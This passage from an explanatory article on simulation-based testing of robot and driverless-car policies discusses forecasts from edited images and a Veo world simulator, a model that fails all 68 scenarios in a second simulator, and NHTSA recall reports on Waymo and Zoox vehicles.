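|---|---|---|
| Edited images: rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited images: average error | 10 points | 19 points |
| Real images: rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real images: average error | 20 points | 21 points |

With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to 9 percentage points even if the forecasts were perfect. The first policy's error is therefore about as small as this test could measure. The second policy's error is about twice as large, although Majumdar and colleagues describe it as roughly in the range of noise. Forecasts from real images were no more accurate overall, but there were only a fifth as many real images. The editing may therefore contribute less to the error than the assumption that an unfamiliar image means a failure.

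Some of the forecasts would have been hard to guess. The method correctly ranked changing the table height by a few centimetres as more harmful than having a person stand near the table. The height change cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while the person made little difference. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts. Retraining on these demonstrations raised success rates under those conditions two- to sevenfold.

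However, the method can forecast the effects only of changes that a camera can see. It would find neither of the gripper's failure regions, because a heavy box looks the same as a light one. In addition, people chose the twelve changes, so the method would not test a condition that nobody thought of.

### A video model as the simulator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) simulate whole episodes with Veo 2, a video generator they trained further on robot recordings. The model receives the current images from four cameras and the arms' planned movements, and generates what the cameras would show next. The controller responds to the generated images, and this loop continues for eight seconds. People then judge whether the task succeeded.

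The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a VLA model. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The real robot failed less often in matching scenes, so some of the simulated failures must have been false alarms.

They also used an image editor to change the background, add small or large toys, or replace the target object, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best version of the model, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. This measure compares each condition with those that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest difference in real success rate, and averages these differences over all conditions. The conditions that the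 simulator misordered therefore had similar real success rates. Both figures come from only a handful of conditions, so they are rough.

The videos also showed that when the instruction named an unfamiliar object, such as a pink brush, the arm often reached for a familiar one, such as a banana. This failure resembles the memorised motions that Chen and colleagues found in π0.5.

In a separate search for dangerous behaviour, the simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated the scenes with real props. These are selected examples, so they don't show what share of the simulator's predictions of dangerous behaviour would be correct.

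The video model simulates contact poorly, particularly with small objects. In one episode, it generated a new object while the gripper was handling another. The model also has no setting for friction or mass, so a tester couldn't use it to map region A.

### One model in two simulators

Kim tested a version of GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite, in two physics simulators. The model succeeded in 97.65% of that suite's tests in MuJoCo but failed all 68 of ROBOGATE's scenarios in Isaac Sim. Chance can't explain the difference, because by the 3/n rule the model's true success rate on such scenarios is below about 4.4%.

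Kim concludes that high benchmark scores do not show that a model is ready for industrial use. Kim writes that the environment, camera, instructions and starting conditions were the same in both simulators, but then explains the result by listing different objects, table layouts and camera placements, so the comparison changed the task as well as the simulator.

Several details suggest a mismatch in the setup. The model trained with a front camera and a wrist camera, whereas Kim describes a single screen-capture camera in Isaac Sim. The connecting software also multiplies the model's position changes by 2 cm and its rotations by 0.05 radians. If those factors differ from the ones used in training, the arm can move in the right direction but stop in the wrong place. All 68 failures were missed grasps, even with standard objects and lighting. The other six VLA models in the test also scored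 zero, and Kim suspects that one of them, which collided in 66 scenarios, had an error in action scale.

A hand-written controller completed all 68 scenarios, so the tasks are possible. But such a controller presumably doesn't use camera images or depend on how a neural network's outputs are scaled, so its success doesn't show that the images or the scaling were correct for the learned models.

The model's fragility could still be part of the explanation. A new camera viewpoint alone made π0 fail most of its LIBERO tests, and an operator who mounts a camera in a new place may see a similar drop. A fairer test would copy a LIBERO scene into Isaac Sim and replay the actions from a successful demonstration. If the arm missed the object, the cause would be the action conversion, the copied scene or the physics, because the replay doesn't use the model. If the arm succeeded, the tester could run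 the model with its original cameras, then change the rendering, objects and layout one at a time. Without such a test, the 0 out of 68 result can't be attributed to the model alone.

The comparison also doesn't show which simulator is closer to reality. Kim plans 500 trials on a real arm to check ROBOGATE's failure boundary.

### Floods, smoke and school buses

Recall reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe conditions that deployed driverless vehicles handled badly. The reports below do not state which parts of the driving software are learned or how the companies had tested it.

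On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted when and where its cars drive, using weather information and map changes. This lowers p(ξ) for floods and leaves f(ξ) unchanged.

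A parameter search could have included this condition, with the depth of the water and the speed limit as parameters. Because the car detected the water, the test wouldn't need realistic images of a flood. A tester could tell the planning software that there was a flood ahead. But the simulated water would need physical effects. If it were only a coloured surface, the car would drive through it, reach its destination and pass the test.

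Smoke is harder to simulate usefully. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the robotaxi company Zoox reported that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. A search could vary the smoke's density, but the results would depend on whether the simulated sensors reacted to smoke as real ones do.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a much more ordinary condition, a stopped school bus. Some Waymo cars stopped for the bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars already had a feature for making way for buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, and the software began to classify a stopped car as blocking the bus. Waymo identified the first known case, on 22 September,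 through field monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November.

School buses and stop arms are easy to list as parameters, but the failure depended on how two functions interacted. A search would therefore also have to vary the positions and movements of the vehicles until the car's software classified it as being in the way. The test would also need a suitable definition of failure, because these incidents caused no collisions and a score based only on the distance to other road users could count every run as a success. Since the behaviour appeared with a particular release, it would be sensible to rerun a suitable set of school-bus scenarios on every new version.

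### Narrowing the gaps

Rerunning a simulated failure in a second simulator can expose a false alarm. Koren and colleagues did this with a fast simulator and a detailed one. But two simulators can share an error, such as treating every box as rigid. ANYbotics uses two simulators, partly for speed. It first runs newly trained navigation models through about 400 tests in Isaac Gym, which takes less than ten minutes. It then runs the most promising models with the robot's full software in Gazebo, where the same number of tests takes over four hours, before trying them on the real robot.

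Only real trials can measure the gaps directly. If the gripper's tester picks 20 simulated failures at random and 15 of them also happen on the real gripper, the share of simulated failures that are real is probably between 51% and 91%. These trials don't measure the failures that the simulator missed, so the tester also needs real trials in conditions where the simulated gripper passed. If 60 random trials in those conditions produce no failures, the real failure rate there is probably below about 5%.

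Field logs can reveal conditions that nobody listed. MazraehKhatiri proposes pairing Surrealist with a monitor that watches a drone's control signals during flight. The monitor is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal signals and reproduces erratic ones poorly, so it can flag a strange flight even if the drone lands safely. Surrealist can then rebuild that flight and search for worse versions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors for such policies.

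Logs contain only past events, and the next failure may take a different form. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes. A tester who rebuilt only the Phoenix incidents might vary the signs but not the cones.

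Generative models can suggest conditions before they occur. For their safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with matching instructions, then had a language model discard any that lacked a hazard or an ambiguity, or whose danger was clear from the picture or the instruction alone. The scissors on the laptop came from this process. Testers therefore don't have to think of every hazard themselves. However, the suggestions don't show how often each hazard occurs, so they are useful for falsification but can't provide a failure rate.

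Each suggestion also needs a simulator that can model it accurately. If a model proposes damp boxes, the gripper's tester needs simulated cardboard that sags as real damp cardboard does. Otherwise, it would be easier to wet some boxes and test the real gripper on them.
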